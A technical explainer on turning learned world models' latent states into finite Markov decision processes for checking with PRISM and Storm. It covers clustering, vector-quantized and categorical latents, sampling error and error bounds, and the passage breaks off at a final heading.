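# Discretizing latent spaces of learned world models into finite Markov decision processes

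## World models, finite decision processes and model checking

A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state and reward from the current state and an action. Engineers use world models to plan a robot's movements or to train an agent on simulated experience. The model is usually a neural network that represents the current situation as a vector of real numbers, called the latent state. A probabilistic model checker is a program that computes, for example, the probability that a system ever enters an unsafe state. It works on a finite list of states with an explicit probability for every transition between them, which a neural world model does not provide.

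Discretization sorts a learned world model's latent vectors into finitely many groups, treats each group as a single state, and estimates how likely each group is to follow another under each action. The result is a finite Markov decision process, which a model checker can analyze. Because this process is an approximation, an answer computed on it is only as good as the provable bound on its distance from the process it represents.

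### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of

- a set of states, one of them the initial state;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives a number for each state and action;
- a labelling, which attaches to each state the properties that hold there, such as "goal" or "unsafe".

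A finite MDP has a finite number of states and actions, and its transition function is a table. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the example of a robot on a three-by-two grid. In one square, the action "east" moves the robot with probability 0.6 and leaves it in place with probability 0.4.

A learning algorithm maximizes rewards, while a specification refers to labels. For example, *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) defines the unsafe set as the set of states labeled "unsafe".

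A process is Markov if the distribution of its next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Whether this holds depends on what the states record. For a moving ball, the state must include velocity as well as position, because a ball at a given spot may be moving left or right. Merging states can similarly destroy the Markov property by discarding information that the future depends on.

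A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may look at the whole history, but a memoryless policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ looks only at the current state, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that memoryless policies suffice when the aim is to maximize or minimize the probability of reaching some target. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain, a process with probabilities alone:

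$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Suppose a machine has three states: running, goal and failed. The last two are final. From "running", the action "fast" keeps the machine running with probability 0.90, brings it to the goal with probability 0.08 and makes it fail with probability 0.02. For the action "slow", the corresponding probabilities are 0.95, 0.045 and 0.005. A policy that chooses each action with probability 0.5 induces a Markov chain with the average probabilities, 0.925, 0.0625 and 0.0125.

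### One chain solved by hand

How likely is the machine to fail eventually if it always runs fast? Let $x$ be that probability, starting from "running". After one step the machine has failed (probability 0.02), or has reached the goal and can no longer fail (0.08), or is back where it began and faces the same $x$ (0.90). So

$$x = 0.90\,x + 0.08 \cdot 0 + 0.02 \cdot 1, \qquad x = \frac{0.02}{0.10} = 0.2.$$

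A probabilistic model checker does the same with thousands or millions of unknowns, one for each state. It can solve the equations exactly by elimination, but the most common algorithm, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, is value iteration, which starts from $x = 0$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. In this example it yields 0.02, then 0.038, then 0.0542, and after ten rounds 0.130. The $k$-th value is the probability of failing within $k$ steps.

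With both actions available, the checker takes a minimum or maximum over actions in the equation. Always running slow gives a failure probability of 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, which halves the risk but raises the expected number of steps from 10 to 20. Every policy's failure probability lies between 0.1 and 0.2. These tools write such queries as `Pmin=? [F "failed"]`, where F means "eventually". A query can also check whether a bound holds under every policy, or exclude some states along the way, as in "reach the goal without entering a hazard". Model checking can therefore verify a claim about all policies or find a policy that satisfies the specification.

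The output's precision can mislead, because small errors in the transition table become larger errors in the result. Raising the fast machine's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.03, and lowering its probability of staying by the same amount, increases the eventual risk from 0.20 to 0.27. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, show the effect in a larger model of a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. The full game has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. They then let the probability of each face of the die, nominally 1/6, vary between 5/36 and 7/36. The best achievable winning probability then ranges from 0.4315, if the uncertainty works against the players, to 0.7961, if it works for them. In this game, a shift of 1/36 in the die's probabilities matters more than the players'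 choices. Similar sensitivity is to be expected when a transition table is estimated from data.

### What PRISM and Storm read

The two tools that recur in this literature are PRISM and Storm. Both accept models in the PRISM language, in which a person writes rules over named variables ("if the raven is one step away and the die shows a raven, the game ends"), and the tool expands the rules into states. A learned model has no such rules to write down. The other way in is to hand over the expanded table itself. In the plain-text format that Storm's *Languages* page documents, the fast machine takes six lines:

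```
dtmc
0 0 0.90
0 1 0.08
0 2 0.02
1 1 1.0
2 2 1.0
```

The first line declares a discrete-time Markov chain. Each later line gives a source state, a target state and a probability. For an MDP, another column gives the action number. A second file lists the labels, here "goal" for state 1 and "failed" for state 2, and rewards can go in separate files. PRISM reads a similar set of files. Labels matter more here than in a hand-written model because, as Storm's *Properties* page explains, explicit models have no variables, so a query can select states only by the labels already attached to them.

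Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *UMB*, criticize these text formats as ad hoc, specific to one tool and slow for large models, and propose replacing them with a common binary format. PRISM supports it from version 4.10 and Storm in version 1.12. The new format changes how fast a table loads, but the table must still contain the same numbers.

### Why a latent vector does not fit

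Researchers use "world model" loosely, for anything from a video generator to the implicit predictions inside a large policy. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, trace the idea to work in psychology and control theory and define a world model functionally, as a model of how an environment evolves under actions. In its standard form, it predicts the next state from the current state and action. Under this definition, a state may be an image, a latent vector, a set of physical quantities or a list of symbolic facts, but only the symbolic form is likely to give a finite state space without discretization.

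*When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes a two-part latent state in DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent built around a world model. A recurrent vector $h_t$ acts as memory, and the network computes it deterministically from the previous step, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. A random part $z_t$ represents the current observation. When predicting without an observation, the model samples $z_t$ from a distribution that depends on $h_t$. The model uses the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The agent learns its policy entirely on trajectories that the model generates.

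The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is a Markov state, since the next pair depends only on it and the action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that $z_t$ can be either a Gaussian vector or a set of categorical variables. But $h_t$ is a real vector in both cases, so even the categorical version does not have a finite set of states.

Although a computer stores each number in finitely many bits, there are far too many possible latent vectors for a model checker to enumerate. According to Storm's website, most techniques in probabilistic model checking hold the full system in memory and solve very large systems of equations over it. Two 32-bit numbers already have $2^{64}$ combinations, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Even a coarse grid is too large in many dimensions, since ten intervals along each of 32 coordinates make $10^{32}$ cells. Estimating transition probabilities for individual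 vectors is also impractical. A trajectory almost never returns to exactly the same real vector, so a table indexed by vectors would contain only one observed transition per row.

### From samples to a checked answer

The remedy is to group vectors, and the work around the grouping follows much the same course whichever method does it.

1. Sample transitions. Run a policy in the original model, meaning whichever process one wants to abstract, and record each state, action, reward and next state.
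2. Encode the states. A function called the encoder, written $\phi$, maps each original state to one of finitely many abstract states. All the original states that land on the same abstract state form its cell.
3. Estimate the table. For each abstract state and action, count how often each abstract state came next, or train a network that outputs those probabilities. Average the rewards likewise.
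4. Attach labels to the abstract states.
5. Check the finite MDP against the specification.
6. Carry the result back to the original model, with an allowance for the difference between the two.

Step 3 introduces ordinary sampling error. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 steps from one cell under one action, of which 900 stay in the cell, 80 reach the goal and 20 fail. The estimated row matches that of the fast machine, so the checker again returns 0.2. Only the 100 steps that left the cell inform this estimate, and 20 of them failed, so its standard error is $\sqrt{0.2 \cdot 0.8/100} = 0.04$. A 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.28. This interval accounts only for sampling error, and if the cell mixes states with different risks, more data will not correct the error that the mixing causes.

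Step 4 can introduce errors when a cell contains both safe and unsafe states, because either label is wrong for part of the cell. Labeling it "unsafe" overstates the danger, while labeling it "safe" hides the unsafe states. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) rules this out by assuming that the encoder preserves labels, so that an original state and its abstract state always have the same ones.

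Step 6 is possible because a latent policy can run in both the finite MDP and the original model. A latent policy chooses its action from the abstract state alone, so it runs in the finite MDP unchanged. To run it in the original model, one encodes the current state with $\phi$, lets the policy pick an action, and executes that action. If the original actions are continuous, a second learned function first translates the abstract action into a continuous one. Step 6 then compares the behaviour of one policy in two models. A result about the finite MDP does not directly apply to a neural policy that reads the full latent vector, because that policy may act differently on two vectors in the same cell.

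### Three systems, two gaps

Discretizing a neural world model involves three systems: the environment, the neural model trained to imitate it, and a finite MDP built from the transitions of one of these two. An error bound on the finite MDP is relative to the system that supplied the transitions. If that was the neural model, the bound limits how far the finite MDP can deviate from the neural model, but it does not account for the neural model's own errors about the environment.

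Suppose that the real machine, always running fast, fails with probability 0.03 per step and reaches the goal with 0.08, so that its eventual risk is 0.273. A neural model has learned 0.02 in place of 0.03, and its risk is 0.2. The finite MDP reproduces the neural model almost perfectly, with a failure probability of 0.021 and a risk of 0.208. A certificate that the abstraction is accurate to within 0.01 would be correct, and the real risk would still be 0.065 higher than the checked one. By the triangle inequality,

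$$|V_{\text{env}} - V_{\text{finite}}| \le |V_{\text{env}} - V_{\text{neural}}| + |V_{\text{neural}} - V_{\text{finite}}|,$$

where $V$ is the value of the same policy in each system. Discretization bounds only the second term on the right.

The main published method avoids the first term because it samples the environment. Delgrange and colleagues run a trained policy in the environment, record its traces and learn the encoder and the finite MDP from them. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) describes a successor method that does the same. The finite MDP is itself the world model, with no separate real-valued model between it and the environment. Delgrange and colleagues' theorems would apply to a Dreamer-style network if one treated the network as the original model and it met their assumptions, but the conclusions would then cover only the network, not the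 environment.

Sampling from a neural model is still useful because it takes little compute and an engineer can draw a thousand successors from any chosen latent vector. Most environments don't allow this, and the 2021 paper names the lack of such repeated draws as an obstacle to measuring the error directly. Samples from the environment also don't help in places they never covered. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a promising shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data doesn't include the forklifts that use it.

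### Measuring the gap

Five notions do most of the work in comparing a finite MDP with its original.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Suppose the true row for "running" is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for running, goal and failed, and the estimated row is (0.85, 0.10, 0.05). The probabilities differ most for the event "the machine stops running", which has probability 0.10 under the true row and 0.15 under the estimated row, so the distance is 0.05.

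The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, 0.02 must move from running to goal and 0.03 from running to failed. If these moves have lengths 1 and 3, the Wasserstein distance is 0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.11. If every two distinct states are at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance always equals the total variation distance, which is 0.05 here. Setting these distances to 1 is the natural choice for a finite MDP whose states are only names.

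A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. When all distinct states are at distance 1, this is the largest difference between any two of the function's values. The eventual failure probability is 0.2 in "running", 0 in "goal" and 1 in "failed", so its constant is 1. By a duality theorem, if a function has constant $K$ and two distributions are at Wasserstein distance $W$, the function's averages under the two distributions differ by at most $KW$. Here the averages are 0.20 and 0.22, so they differ by 0.02, which is within the limit of 0.05. Bounds on values come from applying this inequality at every step of the process.

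The discounted reachability value replaces the plain probability of reaching a target with the expected value of $\gamma^{t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps until the process first reaches the target and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. A run that never reaches the target counts as zero. For failure of the fast machine, the value is $0.02\gamma/(1 - 0.90\gamma)$, which is 0.182 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.095 for $\gamma = 0.9$. It approaches the true probability of failure, 0.2, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ it is less than half that probability.

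The stationary distribution is the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. It is uninformative for a machine that stops for good, so suppose the machine returns to "running" one step after reaching "goal" or "failed". When run fast, it spends 90.9 per cent of its time in "running", 7.3 per cent in "goal" and 1.8 per cent in "failed". Delgrange and colleagues assume that the original model settles into such a distribution from any starting state, and argue that tasks which reset after each episode satisfy this. They measure the error of the finite MDP as an average over the stationary distribution, so each state counts in proportion to how often the policy visits it. If the policy spends one per cent of its time in a state, an error of 0.5 in total variation in that state's row of the table adds only 0.005 to the average.

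## Clustering latent vectors into abstract states

Clustering is the simplest way to obtain an encoder. An engineer takes a trained world model, leaves its weights alone, collects the latent vectors it produces and sorts them into groups of neighbours. (Other methods learn a discrete codebook while the world model trains.)

### From rollouts to clusters

The engineer collects the vectors by running a policy in the world model from many initial situations. In a Dreamer-style model, each vector must be the full pair $(h_t, z_t)$, because clustering $z_t$ alone would discard the model's memory.

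A latent vector can have thousands of coordinates, so most pipelines reduce the dimension first. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the few directions along which the vectors vary most. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) instead propose linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which keeps the directions that best separate states in which an agent chose different actions. They argue that a reduction loses little if the agent's action remains as predictable as before. They also scale every coordinate to mean zero and variance one so that coordinates with large values don't dominate the distances between vectors.

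The usual clustering algorithm is k-means. It looks for $K$ centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ that minimize the total squared distance from the vectors to their nearest centres,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{\phi(x_i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the number of the centre nearest to $x_i$. The algorithm assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The function $\phi$ is then the encoder, and it works on new vectors as well as old ones.

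A Gaussian mixture replaces the centres with bell-shaped distributions, each with its own width and orientation, so it can fit elongated clusters. The encoder returns the most probable cluster for each vector. *DeepSeer* (2023) applies PCA and then a Gaussian mixture to the internal vectors of recurrent neural networks. Hierarchical clustering starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The engineer can change the number of clusters without rerunning the algorithm, but a standard implementation compares all pairs of vectors, about 20 billion for a sample of 200,000. It also has no rule for assigning new vectors to clusters, so the engineer has to add one, such as choosing the cluster with the nearest mean.

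### Labels, counts and the exported table

None of these algorithms uses labels, so the engineer has to split any cluster whose vectors have different labels. Each abstract state becomes a pair of cluster number and label. For example, cluster 15 is split into "15" and "15, goal". This requires a label for every latent vector. A simulator can usually provide the label, but when the world model generates the rollout, a classifier has to infer the label from the latent vector, and the classifier's errors carry over into the finite MDP.

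Next comes the counting. Let $N(c,a,c')$ be the number of recorded steps that lead from cell $c$ to cell $c'$ under action $a$. The estimated transition probability is

$$\hat P(c' \mid c,a) = \frac{N(c,a,c')}{\sum_{c''} N(c,a,c'')},$$

and the estimated reward $\hat R(c,a)$ is the mean reward over the same steps.

The engineer can export the table in Storm's plain-text format or turn it into a PRISM program. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) gives a simplified example for a medical MDP, in which a single integer variable holds the current state's number. Volk and colleagues build models for Storm directly from Python, so the script that counts the transitions can also construct the MDP.

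### Near vectors with different futures

Clustering relies on the assumption that nearby latent vectors behave alike, which can fail where it matters most. Suppose a drone flies towards a post, and one latent coordinate gives its sideways distance from the line at which a rotor just clips the post. At −0.01 the drone crashes, and at +0.01 it passes. Two other latent vectors, 3 units apart, describe the drone far from the post, and it lands safely from both.

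Merging the two vectors near the post adds $2 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0002$ to the k-means objective, while merging the two in open air adds $2 \times 1.5^2 = 4.5$. If k-means has three clusters for these four vectors, it merges the two near the post, whose true crash probabilities are 1 and 0, and separates the two in open air, which have the same future. When the policy visits both positions near the post equally often, the merged state has a crash probability of 0.5, and more data would not change this.

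PCA can make the problem worse. If the vectors vary little along the direction that separates a crash from a near miss, PCA drops that direction before the clustering begins.

*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) tests whether clusters of hidden vectors match automaton states, using recurrent networks trained to recognize regular languages, where the correct finite automaton is known. Some clusters contained vectors from two automaton states, and some automaton states were spread across several clusters. Accuracy depended heavily on the clustering method and its settings, and the paper concludes that an off-the-shelf algorithm is not enough.

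One response is to change the distances between vectors by appending the world model's predicted rewards and termination probabilities for the next few steps to each vector before clustering. This moves the crashing drone's vector away from the passing drone's. Another is to group by observed transitions. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) clusters scores computed from pairs of consecutive observations, so the groups reflect which states can follow which.

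### Clustering in published systems

Few papers appear to cluster the latent vectors of a trained neural world model for model checking. The most similar methods cluster either an environment's observations or the hidden vectors of recurrent networks trained for other purposes. Delgrange's 2026 proposal for verifiable world models cites methods that instead learn the discrete states during training.

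Tappler and colleagues' method, CASTLE, clusters observations and uses a model checker to compute a policy. They record 2,500 episodes of a trained agent, reduce and scale the observations, run k-means and attach the labels "goal" and "bad". A learning algorithm then arranges the sequences of clusters and actions in a tree, with one node for every distinct history. It merges two nodes if their labels agree and what follows them does not differ significantly in the data. The model checker, PRISM, computes the policy most likely to reach the goal. They use this policy to collect 50 more episodes, and repeat the cycle 15 or 25 times.

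| Task | Clusters | States in the finite MDP | Performance of the computed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link pendulum) | 256 | 472 | reaches the height within 100 steps in 42% of cases |
| Lunar Lander | 512 | 1,122 | lands in 81% of cases |
| Mountain Car | 256 | 363 | mean reward −136 (trained agent: −110) |
| Cartpole (balance a pole) | 128 | 213 | mean reward 195, the threshold for success |

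Without clustering, each of the 210,000 to 560,000 recorded observations would have become a separate state. The figures for Acrobot and Lunar Lander come from hand-picked features. With LDA instead, the finite MDPs were about as large, but success fell to 4 per cent on Acrobot and 35 per cent on Lunar Lander, so the choice of dimensions to keep affected success far more than the number of states did.

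The merging step explains why there are more states than clusters. If the route into a cluster predicts what comes next, the cluster becomes several states. This would not separate the two drone positions, however, if the drone reached both through the same clusters.

In Tappler and colleagues' model, the current observation alone does not determine the abstract state. To run a policy, they keep weights on up to four candidate states and draw the action according to those weights. The policy that acts in the environment therefore differs from the one PRISM evaluated, and PRISM's success probability may not apply to it. Their evidence that the model is accurate is how well these policies perform.

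*Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang et al., 2019) clusters the hidden vectors of networks that classify movie reviews and artificial strings. Like $h_t$ in a world model, each vector summarizes the network's input so far. The method starts with two clusters, merges histories much as CASTLE does, and adds clusters one at a time until the resulting automaton agrees with the network on a required share of inputs.

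On IMDB film reviews, they report 96 per cent agreement, against 62 per cent for the method of *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018), which also clusters hidden vectors but keeps only the most frequent transitions. This difference is a good reason to keep the probabilities. Agreement on the final label is still a weak test for model checking, because an automaton can produce the right label with inaccurate probabilities. *LUNA* (2023) extends this kind of analysis to large language models.

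### The number of clusters

Using more clusters puts fewer dissimilar vectors in the same cluster, but leaves fewer samples for estimating each row of the table. In *DeepStellar*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2019) apply PCA to the hidden vectors of recurrent networks, divide the reduced space into a regular grid instead of clustering it, and count transitions to obtain a Markov chain without actions.

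For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, dividing two dimensions into five intervals each gave 28 states and 162 distinct transitions. Dividing six dimensions into 40 intervals each gave 194,765 states and 213,978 transitions, or 1.1 successors per state. A typical row of the larger chain's transition table assigns probability 1 to the only successor seen in the data, so the chain has memorized its sample.

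Du and colleagues used similar chains to detect manipulated speech recordings. A detector that compared the visited states scored 0.89 with three dimensions and ten intervals, but 0.5, equivalent to guessing, with six dimensions and 40 intervals.

The number of clusters does not determine the size of the model when a merging step follows. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, the automaton for IMDB grew from 5 states with two clusters to 1,505 with ten, and agreement with the network sometimes fell as the number of clusters increased. For strings of balanced parentheses, the automaton shrank from 26 states with six clusters to 13 with ten.

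A common heuristic is to increase $K$ until the k-means objective starts to fall more slowly. Tappler and colleagues started with this heuristic, but found that using more clusters gave better policies and required more computation. The heuristic measures only how tightly the vectors sit around their centres, which can be a poor predictor of their futures, as the drone example shows.

### The policy that collects the data

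The sampling policy determines which cells appear and how much each vector counts within its cell. It can also make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose a cell contains some vectors in which a car is far from an obstacle and others in which it is close. The sampling policy accelerates when the car is far, with a collision risk of 0.01, and brakes when it is close, with a risk of 0.2. The abstract MDP then assigns the cell a risk of 0.01 for accelerating and 0.2 for braking, so a checker that minimizes collisions selects acceleration for the whole cell, even when the car is close.

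If accelerating close to the obstacle has a risk of 0.9, then always accelerating in this cell has an average risk of $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.099$. If braking is harmless when the car is far away, always braking has an average risk of 0.02. The table ranks the two actions in the wrong order because the data for one action came from a different part of the cell than the data for the other.

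A neural world model can fix this problem, unlike a log of real driving, because the engineer can return to any stored latent vector, apply every action and sample the successors. Both rows then average over the same 1,000 vectors, giving 0.099 and 0.02. These values still depend on the 900-to-100 mixture, which another policy could change.

### Actions with few or no samples

If the data contain no step from cell $c$ under action $a$, the count formula gives 0/0. With a neural world model, the first remedy is to sample more steps. If that is impossible, the engineer can delete the action from the cell, but a statement about "all policies" then covers only policies that never take that action there. For a safety query, it is more cautious to send the action to an extra state labeled "unsafe".

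Rare pairs are more dangerous than unseen ones because the formula still gives them a probability. An action tried once that happened to reach the goal gets an estimated probability of 1, and a checker that searches for the best policy will use that estimate. The engineer can treat every pair below some minimum count as unseen. Alternatively, the engineer can replace the probabilities with ranges, which gives an interval MDP, and have Storm compute the worst case. Volk and colleagues did this for the die in their board game. If no failures occur, a 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability is 0.26 after ten tries and 0.003 after 1,000.

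Laplace smoothing deals with individual transitions that the sample missed. It adds a small number $\alpha$ to the count of each possible successor:

$$\hat P_\alpha(c' \mid c,a) = \frac{N(c,a,c') + \alpha}{N(c,a) + k\alpha}.$$

Here $N(c,a)$ is the total count for the row and $k$ is the number of possible successors. The formula works well only if the engineer knows which successors are possible. With 50 samples, $\alpha = 1$ and all 256 cells treated as possible successors, 84 per cent of the row's probability comes from the added counts.

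### How accurate the frequencies are

*Online Bin Covering with Frequency Predictions* (2024) gives a standard result for estimating a distribution over $k$ outcomes from independent draws. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the absolute errors of the $k$ estimated probabilities add up to at most $\varepsilon$ if the number of draws is at least

$$\max\left\{ \frac{4k}{\varepsilon^2},\; \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta} \right\}.$$

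A summed error of $\varepsilon$ is a total variation distance of $\varepsilon/2$. With ten possible successors, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and $\delta = 0.05$, estimating one row takes 4,000 samples.

The whole table needs many more samples. CASTLE's finite MDP for Mountain Car has 363 states and three actions, so its table has 1,089 rows. For all of them to be this accurate at once with 95 per cent confidence, $\delta$ must fall to 0.05/1,089. If each row again has ten possible successors, each needs about 8,500 samples, and the table needs 9.3 million steps even if they are spread evenly over the rows. Tappler and colleagues used about 490,000. Their policy still worked, presumably because a policy needs accurate rows only for the states it visits and because the formula allows for the worst case.

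A long rollout visits some states more often than others. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, prove that the number of steps needed to learn a chain from a single run depends on two properties of the chain. One is the smallest probability in its stationary distribution. If the chain spends 0.1 per cent of its time in some state, collecting 4,000 samples from that state takes about four million steps. The other is the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the chain mixes, meaning how quickly its current state stops depending on where it started. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) finds a similar trade-off between mixing and sample size when a process also has actions.

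Accurate rows do not guarantee an accurate answer from the model checker. Fix a policy, and let $p$ and $\hat p$ be the probabilities of eventually reaching a target in the true chain and in the estimated one. Suppose that the summed absolute error in every row is at most $\eta$ and that both chains have the same possible transitions. Consider the states outside the target from which the target is still reachable, and let $q$ be the smallest probability, over all of them, of leaving this set within $\ell$ steps. Then

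$$|p - \hat p| < \frac{\ell\,\eta}{q}.$$

The bound divides by $q$ because a process that lingers in the set uses the same slightly wrong rows many times. The fast machine of the previous section leaves "running" with probability 0.10 per step. Raising its failure probability from 0.02 to 0.03 and lowering its probability of staying by the same 0.01 gives $\eta = 0.02$, so the bound is $0.02/0.10 = 0.2$. The actual change is 0.073. The bound also holds with $q$ taken from the estimated chain, which is the one available in practice.

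The condition on possible transitions is essential. For example, a machine might fail with probability 0.001 at each step, reach its goal with probability 0.001 and otherwise keep running. It eventually fails with probability 0.5, but there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 recorded steps include no failure. If none occurs, the estimated chain has no transition to "failed", and the checker returns a failure probability of exactly zero.

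For the sampling policy, comparing the finished model's failure probability with the failure rate in the data does not test the clusters. Suppose that 20 of 100 episodes fail, the other 80 reach the goal, and "failed" and "goal" have their own abstract states. If the engineer estimates the starting cells, action frequencies and transitions from these same episodes, the resulting chain fails with probability exactly 0.2, however the remaining vectors are clustered. This is because every arrival in a cell in the data has a matching departure, so the recorded visit counts already solve the chain's equations. The two probabilities would match even if one cell merged the crashing drone with the passing one. A query can expose bad clusters only if the counts do not already determine its answer, for example the probability of failing within 50 steps or under a different policy.

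## Vector-quantized and categorical latent states

An engineer can design a world model so that its latent state takes finitely many values, rather than clustering its latent states after training. The rest of the network then adapts to these values as it trains. Several well-known world models work this way, mostly because discrete latents improved their agents' scores. These models can still need further discretization before they can be treated as finite MDPs, because they usually have far too many states to list, and the discrete code is often only part of the state.

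### Vector quantization

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder network compresses an input $x$, and a decoder reconstructs $x$ from the compressed version. The VQ-VAE places a codebook between them, a list of $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ that the model learns. The encoder network outputs a real vector $z_e(x)$, and the model looks up the nearest entry,

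$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert,$$

and passes $e_k$ to the decoder. The number $k$ is the code. Suppose the codebook contains (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the encoder network outputs (0.7, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.53 and 0.13, so the decoder receives (1, 0).

Training adjusts a network according to how a small change in its output affects the loss, but a small change to (0.7, 0.2) leaves the nearest entry the same, so the derivative through the lookup is zero. The straight-through estimator instead takes the gradient at the decoder's input and applies it unchanged to the encoder's output. If the resulting update moves the output to (0.4, 0.2), the nearest entry becomes (0, 0) and the input's code changes.

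The codebook entries receive no gradient from the reconstruction, so the loss needs further terms:

$$L = -\log p(x \mid e_k) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2.$$

Here sg ("stop gradient") means training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the codebook loss, pulls the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, pulls the output towards the entry, so that the outputs don't change faster than the codebook can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta = 0.25$ and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave much the same results.

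The codebook loss is the k-means objective for a single vector. Unlike clustering applied to a finished model, training here also moves the encoder's output vectors to positions from which the decoder can reconstruct the input despite the rounding. On a set of small photographs, this made up for most of the loss of precision. The VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per colour value, against 4.51 for a comparable autoencoder with continuous latents.

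A reconstruction loss still doesn't measure what happens next. A drone about to clip a post and one that will just miss it see almost the same image, so one code reconstructs both images well. Vector quantization alone would therefore merge the two states, as k-means did.

### Categorical variables in Dreamer

DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), uses 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each for its latent state instead of a codebook. The encoder outputs a probability for every class, and the model samples one class for each variable. It represents each sample as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. The complete code therefore has 1,024 binary entries, of which 32 are ones.

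Random draws block gradients just as the codebook lookup does, and the remedy is similar. If $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, the model passes on

$$z = \text{sample} + p - \mathrm{sg}[p].$$

The two copies of $p$ cancel, so the value is the one-hot sample, but the gradient is the gradient of $p$. For example, if the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the sample is the second class, later layers receive (0, 1, 0), while training adjusts the three probabilities.

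The encoder computes a distribution over the code from the current image and the recurrent vector $h_t$, and a dynamics predictor computes another from $h_t$ alone. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which measures how badly one predicts the other, so that the model can later run on its own predictions without images.

The encoder network samples its code, so the same image and $h_t$ can produce different codes. A finite MDP needs an encoder $\phi$ that always maps the same input to the same abstract state. Taking the most probable class of each variable would provide one, but the model was trained on sampled codes.

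Hafner and colleagues compared categorical with Gaussian latents on 55 Atari games. The categorical version did better on 42 games and worse on 8, with 5 ties. Its average score, as a fraction of the human world record and capped at 1 for each game, was 0.25, against 0.19 for the Gaussian version. They don't know why, but one of their hypotheses is that a Gaussian fits poorly when the next image could show either of two quite different scenes, because it has only one peak.

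### Finite scalar quantization

Vector quantization has a well-known defect: as the codebook grows, many entries go unused. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, replaced the learned codebook with a fixed grid. The encoder network outputs a few numbers, usually fewer than ten. The model squeezes each into a bounded range and rounds it to an integer. For an odd number of levels $L$, the formula is

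$$\hat z_i = \mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor L/2 \rfloor \tanh z_i\big).$$

With five levels, $z_i = 0.8$ becomes $2 \times 0.664 = 1.33$ and rounds to 1. Three numbers with three levels each give $3^3 = 27$ possible codes. Training again copies the gradient straight through the rounding. It needs neither a codebook loss nor a commitment loss because the grid is fixed.

In an image generator with about 1,000 codes, the model used 81 per cent of the learned codebook's entries when encoding the validation images, against 100 per cent of the grid's. Image quality was nearly the same. Unused entries do no harm in a finite MDP, because the engineer can delete them. The grid's practical advantage is that the engineer sets the number of codes directly, as the product of the number of levels in each dimension.

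*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme in DCWM, a world model for simulated robots. Its latent state has 512 dimensions. Each dimension consists of two numbers, one rounded to five levels and the other to three, which gives 15 possible codes. The model has no recurrent vector and no decoder. A network takes the current code and action and outputs probabilities for the next code, and training compares these with the code of the next observation. A separate network predicts the reward.

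### Discrete against continuous latents

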